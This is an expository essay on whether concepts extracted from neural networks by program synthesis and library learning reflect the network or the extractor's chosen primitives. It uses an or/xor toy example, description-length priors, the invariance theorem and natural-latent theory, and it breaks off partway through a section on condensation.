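# Whether concepts extracted from neural networks reflect the network or the extraction method

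## How compression turns an agent's behaviour into a list of concepts

Interpretability research studies which features of an input a trained neural network picks out and how it turns them into an output. A trained network is a very long list of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so its designers cannot read what it computes the way a programmer reads code. In one family of methods, researchers record what a network does, search for short computer programs that do the same, and look for pieces that recur across those programs. They name the pieces that recur often enough and collect them in a list, and it is natural to read that list as the network's concepts.

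Researchers chose the language of the programs, and the search selects for whatever is short in that language. A recurring piece might therefore reflect the network, the language, or some regularity in the tasks. The *agent* is whatever system produced the behaviour, usually a trained network. The *extractor* is the whole method that turns behaviour or internal activity into concepts, including its basic functions, its measure of length and its search procedure. The *agent's ontology* is the set of distinctions that the agent itself represents and uses in computing its outputs. The question is how much of an extractor's output belongs to the agent's ontology.

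### Primitive sets and programs

Here, a program is an expression built from a fixed set of basic functions and constants, called the *primitive set*. For drawing, the primitive set might contain "move the pen", "draw a unit line", "repeat" and a few numbers. Program synthesis is the search for an expression that turns each example input into the right output.

Examples almost never determine which program is right. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) points out that a typical task has many solutions, including a lookup table that covers only the examples. Some of these programs differ on inputs that nobody tried. Others are *equivalent programs*, which give the same output on every input, so behavioural data cannot distinguish them. An extractor needs a rule for choosing among all these programs, and it usually takes the shortest. The set of primitives also limits which programs the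 search can find. *LILO* notes that leaving out a key primitive can make a complex task unsolvable, while adding superfluous ones can make the search too large to finish.

### Description length as a prior

The preference for short programs has a precise form, the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. In the simplest version, set out by Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, one picks the hypothesis H that minimises

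L(H) + L(D|H)

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to write down the data D for a reader who already has the hypothesis. For an extractor, H is a program and D is the agent's recorded outputs. If the program reproduces every output, nothing more needs to be written, but each output it gets wrong must be listed as an exception, which adds bits. The sum is therefore large both for a lookup table, which makes H long, and for a rule that is too crude, which makes the list of exceptions long.

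Code lengths in bits can be converted to probabilities and back. A usable code can have only a few short codewords: at most two of one bit, at most four of two bits, and so on. Likewise, only a few messages can have high probabilities, because probabilities must sum to one. Grünwald shows that, apart from rounding, every probability distribution P corresponds to a code with lengths −log₂ P, and every code with lengths L corresponds to a distribution with probabilities 2 to the power of −L. Minimising L(H) + L(D|H) is therefore the same as maximising P(H) × P(D|H), which is Bayes' rule for finding the most probable hypothesis. The first factor is the *prior*, the extractor's preference among hypotheses before it has any data on the agent. A researcher who simply takes the shortest program is also using a prior.

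Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, stress that MDL model selection coincides with the standard Bayesian method only for one way of building the codes, and that MDL allows others. This matters little here, because two-part codes for single programs do fit the Bayesian reading. A more important difference is that the MDL tradition treats a prior as a device for getting short codes, and doesn't require anyone to believe that a true hypothesis lies behind the data. In interpretability there is a truth to find, because the network computes its outputs in some particular way, and MDL by itself doesn't guarantee that the shortest description will match that computation.

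The two terms also leave the researcher very different amounts of freedom. If the hypothesis assigns probabilities to the data, Grünwald finds only one reasonable choice for L(D|H), namely −log₂ P(D|H). L(H) has no such anchor. The same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, which puts the procedure "in danger of becoming arbitrary". (A result called the invariance theorem limits how far two general-purpose languages can disagree, though it offers little help with small samples.)

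### One function, two languages

A toy case shows how much depends on L(H). The agents in it have two inputs, A and B, each of which is on or off. "A or B" is true when at least one input is on, and exclusive-or ("xor") is true when exactly one is on. The two functions differ only when both inputs are on.

We can now write programs in two languages. The or-language has the symbols {and, or, not, A, B}, and the xor-language has {xor, and, not, A, B}. Both put each function before its arguments, so brackets are unnecessary. Every symbol takes the same number of bits, which for five symbols is log₂ 5, or about 2.32.

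| Function | In the or-language | In the xor-language |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | or A B (3 symbols, 6.97 bits) | not and not A not B (6 symbols, 13.93 bits) |
| A xor B | and or A B not and A B (8 symbols, 18.58 bits) | xor A B (3 symbols, 6.97 bits) |

Which function is simpler depends on the language. Before any data arrive, the or-language makes "or" 3,125 times as probable as xor, and the xor-language makes xor 125 times as probable as "or". Neither language is obviously rigged, since each has five symbols and can express every function of two inputs.

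If a researcher never sees the agent with both inputs on, both programs fit the record perfectly, and the extractor attributes "or" to the agent if it works in the or-language and xor if it works in the xor-language. More data help, but the language's prior can still determine the result for a while. Suppose the record has sixteen observations and the extractor can correct a faulty program by listing its exceptions, each of which takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the agent computes xor and the record contains two cases with both inputs on, an extractor using the or-language still chooses "or" with two exceptions (14.97 bits) over the correct program (18.58 bits). It chooses xor only when there are at least three such cases. Similarly, if the agent computes "or" and the record contains one such case, an extractor using the xor-language chooses xor with one exception (10.97 bits) over the correct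 program (13.93 bits). It chooses "or" once there are two.

With enough data, the two extractors attribute the same function to the agent, but they express it in different forms. The next step of the method works on those forms.

### How DreamCoder builds a library

*Library learning* means finding fragments that recur across programs and naming them as new functions whenever this shortens the total description. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) built the best-known library learning system, *DreamCoder*, to solve collections of programming puzzles rather than to inspect networks, but the same method can run on any record of behaviour, including a game-playing agent's moves. DreamCoder cycles through three phases.

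In the wake phase, the system searches for the program ρ that maximises P[x|ρ] × P[ρ|L] for each task x, where L is the current library (the primitives plus any functions named so far). When a task consists of input-output examples, P[x|ρ] is 1 if the program reproduces them and 0 otherwise. P[ρ|L] is the description-length prior. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (Wong, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) restates this prior as a product with one probability for each function in the program, so every extra function makes a program less probable. The system uses a neural network to choose which programs to try early, and keeps the best five per task.

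The abstraction phase holds those solutions fixed and changes the library. It picks the L that maximises the product of P[L] and, for every task, the probability of the solution's best *refactoring*, meaning the best equivalent way of writing it. Refactoring exposes shared structure, which is often hidden. The programs for "double every element of a list" and "subtract one from every element" look different when written with only bare recursion, but both can be rewritten to contain the same fragment, which programmers call `map` and which applies a given function to each element. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the programs in this example, so DreamCoder limits how many evaluation steps may separate a program from its rewriting and stores the candidates in a compressed form. P[L] keeps the library small because it shrinks exponentially with the total size of the library's functions.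 The rate is adjustable, and a steeper penalty means fewer concepts.

The dreaming phase trains the neural network that guides the search. Half of the training tasks are ones the system has already solved, and it makes up the other half by running random programs drawn from the library. The cycle then repeats.

Concepts learned this way build on one another. On a set of list-processing problems, Ellis and colleagues report that DreamCoder learned `filter`, used it to define the maximum of a list, used the maximum to define the nth largest element, and used that to sort. The sorting program took five function calls. Written in the original primitives it takes 32, and they estimate that brute-force search would have needed more than 10⁷² years to find that version. If a fragment doesn't enter the library early on, every program that might have used it is longer and harder to find.

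### When a fragment earns a name

*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) gives an explicit formula for the saving from naming a fragment as a new function. The saving starts at minus the size of the function's definition. Each use then adds the size of the shared structure it removes and subtracts the size of the new name. Each use also adds a further saving for any argument that the definition uses more than once, because the caller now writes that argument only once. The paper's tool, Stitch, performs the compression step 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder.

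In the or-language, for example, defining exclusive-or adds 8 units if each symbol counts as one. Each use of the new name removes four fixed symbols (and, or, not, and), adds one for the name itself, and saves two more because A and B each appear once instead of twice. Each use therefore saves 4 − 1 + 2 = 5 units, and n uses save 5n − 8 in total. Naming exclusive-or makes the total three symbols longer if the name is used once, but two symbols shorter if it is used twice. (The new name also enlarges the alphabet from five symbols to six, which increases the length of every symbol to 2.58 bits. If the two programs are all there is to compress, the net saving is about one bit.) The extractor then reports, as a discovery, that the agent has the concept "exactly one of the two".

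An extractor that uses the xor-language cannot discover xor in the same agent, because the language already contains it. It can instead discover "or", which saves 3n − 6 over n uses and so shortens the description from the third use onward. Two extractors can therefore agree on every output of every agent they examine and still present opposite lists of discoveries, because each discovers a concept that the other's language already contained.

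Published work contains the same reversal. In DreamCoder's list-processing experiment, `map` was a primitive. In another experiment in the same paper, Ellis and colleagues started DreamCoder with little more than recursion and a handful of operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp, and it discovered `map`. In *Neural-guided, Bidirectional Program Search for Abstraction and Reasoning*, Alford, Gandhi and colleagues (2021) ran DreamCoder on 36 coloured-grid puzzles about symmetry, with five primitives that included a vertical flip, a clockwise rotation and vertical stacking. It learned to flip horizontally, rotate counterclockwise and stack grids side by side. For a later experiment on some of the same puzzles, with a different search method and no library learning, they wrote a language of six operations that included all three of those discoveries.

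The extracted concepts also depend on the form of the programs the search returns, because Stitch compares programs as written, without rewriting them. Bowers and colleagues give the example of the expressions 2 × 8, 7 × 2 and a bit-shift that doubles 3. All three double a number, but a tool that matches text will not find "doubling" in them unless they are first rewritten into a common form. The same problem arises with exclusive-or. Its eight-symbol program can have "or A B" and "not and A B" in either order without changing length. If the search returns one order for one task and the other order for the next, a text matcher will not detect that the whole program is repeated.

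### Three senses in which a concept can be the agent's

Suppose an extractor that uses the or-language outputs "(A or B) and not (A and B)" as a description of what a network computes. This description could be true of the network in at least three senses.

The weakest claim about an extracted program is that it predicts the network's behaviour. A program for exclusive-or does this for any network that computes exclusive-or, however the network does so. One such network might have a hidden unit for "A or B", another for "A and B", and an output that switches on when the "or" unit is on and the "and" unit is off. A different network might have one unit for "A without B", one for "B without A", and an output that switches on when either is on. The two networks behave identically, so the extractor prints the same program for both. That program describes the parts of the first network correctly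 but those of the second incorrectly, and no further behavioural data would expose the error.

A stronger sense is that the network's activations encode the concept. Researchers usually test this with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some property from those activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses. In the toy case, a flexible enough probe can recover "A or B", xor, and every other function of A and B from any layer that preserves both inputs, whether or not the network uses those functions.

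The strongest sense is that the network uses the concept in computing its output, which is what the agent's ontology requires. Testing this takes an *intervention*, which means changing or replacing some internal part and measuring the effect on the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image network to count black rectangles, then copied pieces of its internal activity from one image's run into another's. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the image patches that contained rectangles with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that activity did not change the output. The probe did much worse on the same patches in the middle layers, even though replacing their activity there could change the answer from one to two. This is one small network on artificial images, and the final-layer result is partly due to the architecture,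 since such networks read their answer from a separate summary position. Still, the experiment shows that neither encoding a concept nor using it implies the other.

Experimenters often delete the information that a probe found and watch for a change in behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that such a deletion should remove the target property completely and leave unrelated information alone. Even when a deletion does this, several accounts of a component's role may predict the same change in behaviour. For this reason, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does.

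Library learning on behaviour alone can identify concepts only in the weakest of these senses. It can suggest what to look for inside the network, but that search has to be done separately.

### Three places a concept can come from

An extracted concept can come from the extractor, from the environment or data, or from the agent. The reversals with exclusive-or, `map` and the horizontal flip come from the extractor, since only the primitives changed. A concept's name can also come from the extractor. In the system that Grand and colleagues built, the compression step extracted "a or e or i or o or u" from a set of text-editing programs and labelled it `fn_42`. A language model then renamed it `vowel_regex` after receiving examples of its use, along with task descriptions that already contained the word "vowel".

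The environment's effect on the list of concepts is easier to overlook. Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder a corpus of line drawings to reproduce and found routines for polygons, circles and spirals in its library, matching the families of shapes in the corpus. The library was readable even though there was no agent under study and DreamCoder was compressing its own solutions to tasks that people had designed. A tidy, meaningful list is therefore weak evidence about an agent, because the structure of the tasks can be enough to produce one.

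*REFACTOR-VLA* (2026), a paper on robot learning, describes compressing 200 episodes from a robot benchmark with a vocabulary of 21 primitives. The procedure found three abstractions in the part of each record that held the verbal instruction. The largest, which accounted for 55% of the total saving, was the template "pick up X, place in basket", which seems to reflect how the benchmark words its instructions. The procedure found no abstractions in the part that held the movements, at any of five thresholds. This result is harder to interpret, because the robot's motions may have had no reusable parts, or the motion primitives may have been the wrong ones for showing them.

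The sampling of tasks can also affect how general a concept looks. Wong and colleagues consider a program that draws a hexagon with sides of length 3. A programmer would want the general function "polygon with sides of any length", but compression may favour "polygon with sides of length 3", because an extra argument adds bits to the description and saves none until the side length varies. An agent that could draw polygons of every size would therefore be assigned the narrow concept if it were tested on only one size.

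It would be easier to isolate what the agent contributes if its concepts were visible without an extractor, and people come close to meeting this condition. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026), participants built black-and-white patterns from a few shapes and operations, and could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" for later trials. Thirty people worked through a sequence in which each pattern extended an earlier one, and another thirty worked through one in which groups of four consecutive patterns shared a hidden part. The researchers compared the helpers people saved most often with those that DreamCoder-style compression of past solutions would select, and scored both by how much they shortened the solutions to the entire sequence.

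In the chained sequence, people's helpers and the compressor's scored about equally well. In the grouped sequence, people's helpers did consistently better, close to what a compressor could achieve with hindsight, and the researchers conclude that people save what they expect to need. This is not a direct test of extracting concepts from human solutions, because the researchers designed the grouped sequence to put backward-looking compression at a disadvantage, and the compressor worked from programs that its own search had found. But only the tasks differed between the two sequences, while the primitives and the measure of length stayed the same. The results from the chained sequence alone would not have shown that people were choosing their helpers by a different rule from the compressor's.

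## Theory: how far description length depends on the language

Which of two functions is much simpler depends on whether they are described in the or-language or the xor-language. Both languages are tiny, and the difference might be smaller between languages as rich as Python and Lisp. A theorem from the 1960s partly supports this idea. It applies to general-purpose languages, in which one can write a program for anything a computer can compute.

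### The invariance theorem

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x in a language U, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest U program that outputs x. The invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The constant depends on the two languages but not on the string. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the standard proof. Let q be the shortest V program for x. Because U is general-purpose, it has an interpreter for V, which is a U program that can run any V program. Placing this interpreter in front of q produces a U program that outputs x, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the interpreter's length. The same interpreter works for every x, so the added length doesn't depend on x. An interpreter for U written in V gives the inequality in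 the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

The proof requires a language that accepts the foreign program unchanged. Bédard describes a machine that can run every program but requires them to be written in unary notation, as a row of 1s. The theorem fails for that machine because unary notation lengthens long programs far more than short ones.

It also fails for the toy languages, and for any extractor whose primitives are too weak to express an interpreter. A translator from the xor-language to the or-language has to write out every xor in full. For example, the function "an odd number of the four inputs are on" takes seven symbols in the xor-language (xor xor A B xor C D), but 36 in the or-language after each xor is replaced by its definition. The gap grows from five symbols with two inputs to 29 with four. If programs in the or-language may define functions and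 reuse them, the definition of xor adds its length only once, much as the interpreter does in the proof. Library learning supplies such definitions, so it can reduce an extractor's dependence on its starting primitives when there are many programs to compress.

### How large the constant is

Bédard calls the constant c irrelevant for strings that are long enough, but the toy programs are only 7 to 19 bits long, so the size of c matters a great deal. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) collects estimates of it. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a language non-arbitrarily, but expected reasonable candidates to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Leonid Levin thought that hundreds would often be too many, because complexity tends to appear in exponents, where only tens of bits may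 be tolerable.

A description-length prior is an expression of this kind, since it gives a hypothesis of L bits a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. Changing the language can lengthen one hypothesis by up to c bits and shorten its rival by up to c bits. With c = 100, the prior odds could therefore differ between two languages by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

The known figures are larger than Levin wanted. John Tromp designed a compact language based on combinatory logic, and its universal program is 425 bits long. Bauwens and colleagues also recall that an interpreter for a language like Pascal once fitted into several kilobytes, which suggests constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits between ordinary programming languages. They call this a rough analogy. Several mathematicians have proposed a standard language, but none has come into wide use.

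These estimates assume that nobody is trying to favour a particular answer, but the theorem also holds for rigged languages. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows this with a short construction. If a string s records the results of a million coin tosses, the shortest program for s on an ordinary computer will almost certainly be about a million bits long. A second computer can be built that outputs s when its input is a single 0, and passes the remaining bits to the ordinary computer when its input starts with 1. The second computer can still run every program, with one extra bit each, but s now has a one-bit program and no string is simpler.

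Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, add that for any two strings one can build a general-purpose machine that reverses their order of complexity. An extractor's designer can do the same by adding a primitive. Any function, however intricate, becomes a one-symbol program once it is a primitive, and the extra symbol in the alphabet makes every other program only slightly longer.

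Even so, researchers sometimes cite the theorem as if it made the choice of language harmless. *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* measures grammars for natural language by counting symbols, yet it calls the MDL measure invariant with respect to the representation language, based on the invariance of Kolmogorov complexity. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, which addresses a similar problem, states more carefully that the effectiveness of MDL is "tied to the encoding scheme" for the grammars.

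### The search for a neutral measure

If no single language is neutral, one could average over all languages and give contrived ones little weight, as Müller tried to do. The rigged computer can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single extra bit, whereas the ordinary computer needs all million bits of s to imitate the rigged one. Contrived computers are therefore hard to imitate, which suggests a way to set the weights. Any universal computer can be fed random bits, and after each bit it processes further input as some other computer would. If this random walk visited each computer a stable fraction of the time, those fractions would be natural weights.

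Müller proved that no such fractions exist for the set of all computers. His proof uses an endless sequence of computers in which each turns into the next with a probability that quickly approaches one, so the walk can move along the sequence and never return. Some smaller sets of computers do have stable fractions, but applying the same reversible relabelling to all the outputs of any such set gives another set that qualifies equally well. Müller interprets this relabelling as renaming the objects that the strings describe, and argues that the same ambiguity will affect every attempt to remove the constant.

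Delahaye and Zenil estimated complexity experimentally, by running many small machines and counting how often each string appeared. The method relies on the coding theorem, by which the probability that a random program outputs a string is 2 to the power of minus the string's complexity, up to a constant factor. Strings that small machines output often should therefore be simple. In the 2008 paper they applied the method to the 4,096 Turing machines with two states and to a quite different formalism, the 256 elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbours. They merged strings that are mirror images or complements of each other, then compared the two frequency rankings using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

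The rankings agreed perfectly for strings of two and three bits, but there were only two and three groups to rank, respectively. The coefficient was 0.94 at four bits, fell to 0.44 at six, and reached 0.80 at twelve. Delahaye and Zenil take this as evidence that the two formalisms converge. The agreement is well above chance from four bits onward, but the comparison at twelve bits covered 11 of 1,056 possible groups.

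Later work reports higher figures. In *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011), Delahaye and Zenil found a correlation of 0.98 between the rankings from three-state and four-state Turing machines. In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012), Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues extended the work to five states, a space of more than 26 trillion machines, and found a correlation of 0.93 with the four-state ranking. Because both comparisons use only Turing machines, they show that the ranking is fairly stable as the machines grow, but they don't test whether a different kind of language would produce the same ranking.

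The invariance theorem limits how much a string's description length can differ between two languages, but the difference can vary from string to string. For example, moving from the or-language to the xor-language lengthens the program for "or" and shortens the program for "xor". The theorem therefore doesn't support the 2011 paper's argument that the remaining constant is not a concern because it is common to all the values and so should not change their order.

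We can apply the values in the 2011 paper to the toy case because a function of two inputs is just a list of four outputs. If we list the cases in the order neither, A only, B only, both, then "or" is 0111 and xor is 0110. Delahaye and Zenil estimate the complexity of these strings at 9.02 and 9.26 bits, which makes "or" about 1.2 times as probable as xor. This preference is much weaker than those of the toy languages, which had odds of 3,125 to 1 and 125 to 1. But if we swap the first two cases, "or" becomes 1011 (9.04 bits) and xor becomes 1010 (9.03 bits), so xor is now very slightly simpler. As in Müller's argument, the machines are the same and only the naming of the cases has changed.

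In *LT²C²*, Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013) designed a language to fit the people they were studying instead of seeking a neutral one. Its programs can print a bit or repeat a block a given number of times, and two adjustable parameters set how much each operation adds to a program's length. With both set to 1, the string 1001001001 has length 10 when printed bit by bit and 3.8 when written as "1, then 001 three times". The language can express every string, and a computer can quickly find the shortest program for any of them, which no algorithm can do for a general-purpose language. The researchers deliberately left it unable to express the digits of π compactly, because people don't notice that pattern.

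Thirty-eight people with programming experience tried to type random sequences of 120 bits. Their sequences had a mean complexity of 48.4 in this language, compared with 53.0 for a pseudo-random generator and 53.9 for atmospheric noise. A predictor that used the language correctly predicted people's next key press 56.2% of the time, rising to 58.1% when Romano and colleagues fitted the parameters to each person. The gain is modest, and its size is uncertain because they fitted on the first 80 symbols and tested on the last 80, so the two sets shared 40 symbols. Still, this approach makes the choice of language a claim about the agent that researchers can test with data, and they can test such claims more directly by observing how an agent learns.

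### What the extractor and the agent each contribute

We can separate the effect of the language from the effect of the data exactly. With a description-length prior, Bayes' rule for two hypotheses gives

log₂ [P(H₁|D) / P(H₂|D)] = [L(H₂) − L(H₁)] + log₂ [P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₂)]

The left side is the log of the posterior odds. The *prior term*, L(H₂) − L(H₁), is the number of bits by which H₁ is shorter than H₂ in the extractor's language. A researcher could calculate it before the agent existed. The remaining term, the *data term*, measures how much better H₁ predicts the agent's recorded outputs than H₂ does. It is the only term that depends on the agent.

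Now suppose that the agent's recorded output is wrong 10% of the time, at random. "Or" and xor give the same probability to every observation except those with both inputs on. When both are on, xor predicts "off" and "or" predicts "on", so a recorded "off" has probability 0.9 under xor and 0.1 under "or". Each such "off" therefore favours xor by log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and each "on" favours "or" by the same amount.

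Before any data, the or-language favors "or" by 11.61 bits. Three "off" observations supply only 9.51 bits, so an extractor using this language still reports "or". A fourth brings the total to 12.68 bits and the odds to about 2 to 1 for xor. The xor-language initially favors xor by 6.97 bits, and an extractor using it switches to "or" after three "on" observations. If the record contains no case with both inputs on, the data term is zero, and each extractor's finding about the agent is determined by its prior alone.

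Because of the noise, these are net counts, in which an observation that favours the wrong rule cancels one that favours the true rule. On average, an observation with both inputs on gives 0.8 × 3.17 = 2.54 bits in favour of the true rule.

The data term depends partly on the agent and partly on whoever chooses the inputs, who decides how often both are on. It also depends on the error rate the extractor assumes. If the extractor assumes 1% instead of 10%, each observation is worth 6.63 bits and two are enough in either language. If it assumes 30%, it takes ten observations in the or-language and six in the xor-language.

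The two extractors' log odds start 18.58 bits apart and stay that far apart however much data they receive, because every observation moves both by the same amount. After ten "off" observations, the odds for xor are about a million to one in the or-language and more than 400 billion to one in the xor-language, so the gap no longer affects what either extractor reports.

### Equivalent programs

All of this depends on the two hypotheses predicting different outputs for some input. Equivalent programs never do, so they assign the same probability to every possible record, whatever the error rate. Their data term stays at zero however many observations are made. The posterior odds between them therefore always equal the prior odds, which come entirely from the extractor.

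*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) includes a general formula that leads to the same conclusion. If a program p outputs the data x, its posterior probability is 2^(−|p|) / m(x), where |p| is the program's length and m(x) is the summed prior probability of all programs that output x. For two such programs, p and q, m(x) cancels out, so the ratio of p's posterior to q's is 2^(|q| − |p|), which does not depend on x.

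The two networks that compute xor are an example. One uses "A or B" and "A and B", and the other uses "A without B" and "B without A". Each network corresponds to a program, and the first network's program is one symbol shorter in the or-language. We could instead use a *without-language* with the symbols {or, without, not, A, B}, where "without A B" means that A is on and B is off. Like the or-language, it has five symbols and can express every function of two inputs.

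| Program for xor | In the or-language | In the without-language |
|---|---|---|
| (A or B) and not (A and B) | and or A B not and A B (8 symbols, 18.58 bits) | without or A B without A not B (8 symbols, 18.58 bits) |
| (A without B) or (B without A) | or and A not B and B not A (9 symbols, 20.90 bits) | or without A B without B A (7 symbols, 16.25 bits) |

Each extra symbol lowers a program's odds by a factor of five, so an extractor using the or-language gives 5 to 1 odds in favor of "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and one using the without-language gives the same odds in favor of "(A without B) or (B without A)". Each answer is correct for a different network. Since an extractor usually reports only the shortest program, a reader wouldn't see that the odds were as low as 5 to 1, or that no observation had contributed to them. Library learning then looks for recurring fragments in whichever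 program the search returned.

One possible defence is that short programs are more likely to be what a network computes. *The Algorithmic Regulator* gives a bound of this type, in which the probability that a program is at least k bits longer than the shortest one is at most a constant times 2 to the power of −k. But the bound assumes a prior under which the data came from running a program made of random bits, and a trained network is not produced that way. Training may well favour computations that are simple in some sense, but the relevant measure is then simplicity for that architecture and training procedure. Showing that a researcher's primitives match that measure would require evidence about the network.

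Another defence is to claim less and treat programs as the MDL tradition treats models. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes these models as languages for expressing useful properties of data. Either program for xor is then acceptable, and preferring the shorter one is a sensible convention, but this defence gives up the claim that the extracted parts are the network's own concepts.

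### When data swamp the prior

Statisticians often respond to worries about priors by saying that, with enough data, people who start with very different priors will reach nearly the same conclusions. This is a good reply for rules that behave differently, even when the constants are large. Suppose c is 10,000 bits, so that the log prior odds can differ by 20,000 bits between two general-purpose languages. At 2.54 bits per observation, about 7,900 observations on which the rules differ would outweigh that difference. A researcher can usually query a network far more often than that.

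Rules that rarely differ are harder to tell apart. If two rules disagree on only one input in a million, random sampling would need nearly eight billion queries to produce the same evidence, though a researcher who can work out where the rules disagree would need fewer. If the primitives can't express a program, or the search never reaches it, the program has in effect a prior probability of zero, and no amount of data will lead the extractor to choose it.

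Swamping therefore works for the weakest of the three senses in which a concept can be the agent's, where the extracted program only has to predict behaviour. Even there, it determines which function the agent computes but not which fragments the program should contain. For the stronger senses, in which the network encodes the concept or uses it to compute its output, a record of behaviour provides no data term for choosing between equivalent programs.

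Intervening on the network can distinguish the two programs. Suppose a researcher thinks that a hidden unit carries "A and B", and silences it while both inputs are on. If the network computes "(A or B) and not (A and B)", its output should switch on. If it computes "(A without B) or (B without A)", both hidden units are already off, so silencing either should leave the output off. With the same 10% error rate, a single "on" provides 3.17 bits of evidence for the first program, which outweighs the wrong program's 2.32-bit advantage in the without-language.

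## Theory: when different extractors must find the same concepts

The invariance theorem limits how much the length of a description can differ between two languages, but not how much its parts can differ. Other theorems give conditions under which any two good descriptions of the same data must contain the same concepts.

These theorems treat a concept as a *latent variable*, or *latent*, which is a quantity that isn't observed directly but that a model uses to explain the data, as a model of gas molecules might use temperature. They measure information by *entropy* instead of program length. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to write down the value of X in the best code for its probabilities. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average number of bits still needed when Y is already known. If H(X|Y) is zero, Y determines X. Entropies depend only on the probabilities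 of the data, so switching from the or-language to the xor-language doesn't change them.

### Natural latents

Suppose the data consist of several observations, X₁ to Xₙ, each of which may be a large batch of measurements. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a *natural latent* as a variable Λ that meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given the value of Λ, the observations are independent of one another. Λ therefore accounts for everything they have in common.
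- Redundancy: each observation determines Λ on its own, so H(Λ|Xᵢ) = 0 for every i.

Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions for separate regions of a gas at equilibrium. We can measure it from any one region, and once we know it, the molecules in one region give no further information about those in another.

Any two natural latents of the same observations X₁ and X₂ determine each other. Let M be any mediator, meaning a variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent once its value is known, and let R be any redundant variable, meaning one that can be computed from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Given M, anything computed from X₁ is independent of anything computed from X₂. Since R can be computed from either, it must be independent of itself given M, which is possible only if each value of M allows just one value of R. M therefore determines R. A natural latent has both properties, so each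 of two natural latents determines the other. Their values may still be labeled differently, as temperatures are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The result also holds approximately. If each observation leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about R, any exact mediator leaves at most 2ε. For example, suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it in two batches. The coin's identity is an exact mediator between the batches, and larger batches leave less uncertainty about it. A single flip leaves 0.47 bits, three flips leave 0.14, and nine leave less than 0.005. With batches of nine, any other exact mediator must therefore leave less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty about which coin was drawn. With single flips the bound is 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing, since the coin's identity is only one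 bit.

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to the observations but may explain them with different latents. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever mediating latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her own mediating latent is natural. The "if" follows from the argument about M and R. The "only if" holds because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Each must then determine Alice's latent on its own, which is the redundancy condition.

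To apply the theorem to the two networks that compute xor, let one observation be the pair of inputs and the other be the output. Xor is then a natural latent, because the inputs determine it and the output equals it. The hidden units of the first network ("A or B" and "A and B") mediate between inputs and output, as do those of the second ("A without B" and "B without A"). The theorem therefore implies that either pair of units determines xor, which is correct. It doesn't imply that the pairs determine each other, and they don't. When exactly one input is on, the first network's units are the same whichever one it is. When the second network's units are both off, the inputs could be both on or both off.

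### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable common to all the observations, but a list of concepts usually includes some that apply to only part of the data. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, deals with many latents at once. Each has a *scope*, the set of observations it contributes to, and latents with the same scope count as one. Each observation must be reconstructible from the latents whose scopes include it.

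In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) compares such a model to an information desk with a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. Information that helps to answer two questions should therefore go in one shared notebook, because if each question had its own copy, the clerk would fetch both copies for a visitor who asked both questions. Unnecessary tags also add to the total, because they make the clerk fetch text that the visitor doesn't need.

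The mathematical version replaces text with entropy. Write Y_S for the latent with scope S. For a set of observations Q, the *conditioned score* is

score(Q) = sum of H(Y_S | all Y_T whose scope T strictly contains S), over every S that overlaps Q

The entropies are conditional because anyone who reads a narrow notebook has also fetched the broader ones and can use them to interpret it. The score is never lower than the joint entropy of the observations in Q. If it equals that entropy for every Q, the model is a *perfect condensation*.

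*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small example in which a fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Three words are then drawn independently, each equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. One word contains 2 bits of information. Two words together contain 3 bits rather than 4 because they share a topic, and all three words contain 4 bits. The table shows the score for four ways of storing this information. The first three are from the paper, and the fourth, added here, puts everything in one block.

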